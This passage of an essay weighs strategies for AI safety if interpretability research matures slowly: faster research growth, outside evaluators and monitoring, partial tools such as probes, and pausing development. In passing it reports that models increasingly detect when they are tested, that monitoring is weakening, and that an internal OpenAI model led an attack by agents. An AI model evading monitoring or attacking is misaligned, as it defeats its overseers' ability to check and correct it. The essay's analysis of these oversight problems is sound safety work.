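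People who expect interpretability to mature in time usually begin by noting that the field is young. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide do this research full time, and points out that computer vision and language processing went from academic curiosities to world-changing technologies within a few years once scaled up.

On this view, extrapolating from the past six years is a mistake, because hardly anybody was working on the problem for most of them. If total effort doubles every year, which is slower than the recent growth in submissions to the field's main workshop, the next two years would contain three times as much effort as the field's entire history, even before counting AI agents. Cammarata adds that if most neurons are already readable, researchers can study networks directly without untangling them first, so the outlook may be "far better than we thought".

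This is a good argument against putting much trust in a rate of 0.053, but a weaker argument for optimism, because a short record can't show whether progress will be slow or fast. The comparison with computer vision is also less encouraging than it looks, because that field had large sets of labelled photographs and anyone could count how many a program got right. Interpretability has grown a great deal since 2023 without resolving any of the four open puzzles.

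The optimistic answer therefore assumes that more effort will produce the missing concepts, or that nobody will need them. Goodfire acknowledges that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can be explained, even in the limit.

### The case for relying on other safeguards

People who expect interpretability to be late can try to make AI safe by other means, such as behavioural tests, monitoring, limits on what a model can access, and outside inspection. Anthropic has begun to give evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators can inspect a company's training process as well as the finished model, and can report incidents.

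This approach can work without interpreting any neurons. METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold were useful even though they came from data on research progress. But inspectors can examine only what exists and publish only what the company allows. Ball quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's own safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His remedy was a contract that lets evaluators publish without Anthropic's editorial control, yet two months later the company redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it could help other developers.

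The larger assumption is that other safeguards will hold up as models improve. Monitoring is already getting harder, and models increasingly suspect it when someone is testing them. Olson adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI have, for competitive reasons, obscured details of how their models process information. If these trends continue, the safeguards meant to replace interpretability will weaken as the need for them grows.

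### The case for partial tools

Perhaps interpretability doesn't have to mature to be useful. Amodei wrote in 2025 that partial progress helps, because each advance makes it easier to see inside models and diagnose their problems. Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme, which Smith helped to set out, already takes this approach, working on safety problems where the team thinks it has a comparative advantage.

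Probes and natural language autoencoders are already useful, even though the long-standing puzzles about neural networks remain unsolved. Relying on such tools is attractive because their usefulness hardly depends on the rate of conceptual progress.

Partial tools have to keep up with new models. Each new model needs its own natural language autoencoder, and somebody has to test whether the autoencoder's descriptions are still accurate. If capable new models start arriving every few months, auditors will have less time to examine each one.

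This answer assumes that the flaws that matter will resemble ones researchers have seen, or at least leave some trace the tools can detect. It also assumes that people will use the tools only for claims the tools can support. A probe that catches most misuse is worth having, but treating a lack of alerts as evidence that a model is safe requires a much higher standard, which no partial tool meets today.

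### The case for waiting

The remaining answer is to hold back the AI until the evidence is good enough. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Olson argues that Anthropic should halt its riskiest research, especially on agents that can create their own successors. She compares this to the voluntary moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments that leading biologists called for in 1974. She also thinks a halt would cost less than investors fear, because businesses aren't yet making full use of existing models.

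Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws limiting how fast AI can improve itself.

As a first step, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's promise to slowing down to about 85 when the only sensible thing to do is stop.

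The illustrative rate gives a rough idea of what different delays would buy. Start with two years and research at twice the old speed, which gives a 19% chance of solving a given puzzle:

| Extra time | Chance of solving a given puzzle |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| 84 days (14 days for each of six models) | 21% |
| One year | 27% |
| Two years | 34% |

Häggström's example assumes six more generations of models, and a 14-day delay for each gives the 84 days. Even that is a generous estimate, because Anthropic could continue capability research with its older models. An advantage of the promise is that it restricts only capability research. Anthropic could use its best model for interpretability during each 14-day delay, which would speed up interpretability relative to capabilities as well as give it more time.

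What people wait to do also matters. Delaying a public release does not reduce risks inside the company. Vonk reports that the model that led the attack by OpenAI's agents was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A hospital or bank, however, can decline to use AI for its most dangerous decisions for as long as the evidence is poor, and it needs no international agreement to do so. It might even choose a weaker model that people understand better, although the weight-sparse models built so far cost far too much to run for this to be practical.

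Waiting assumes that researchers will use the time well, and that either rivals will wait too or the lead is large enough to allow the delay. It also requires a condition for ending the wait. Anthropic's 2027 goal could serve as one, but somebody would first have to specify which problems count, how many a method must find, and who plants the flaws for the test.
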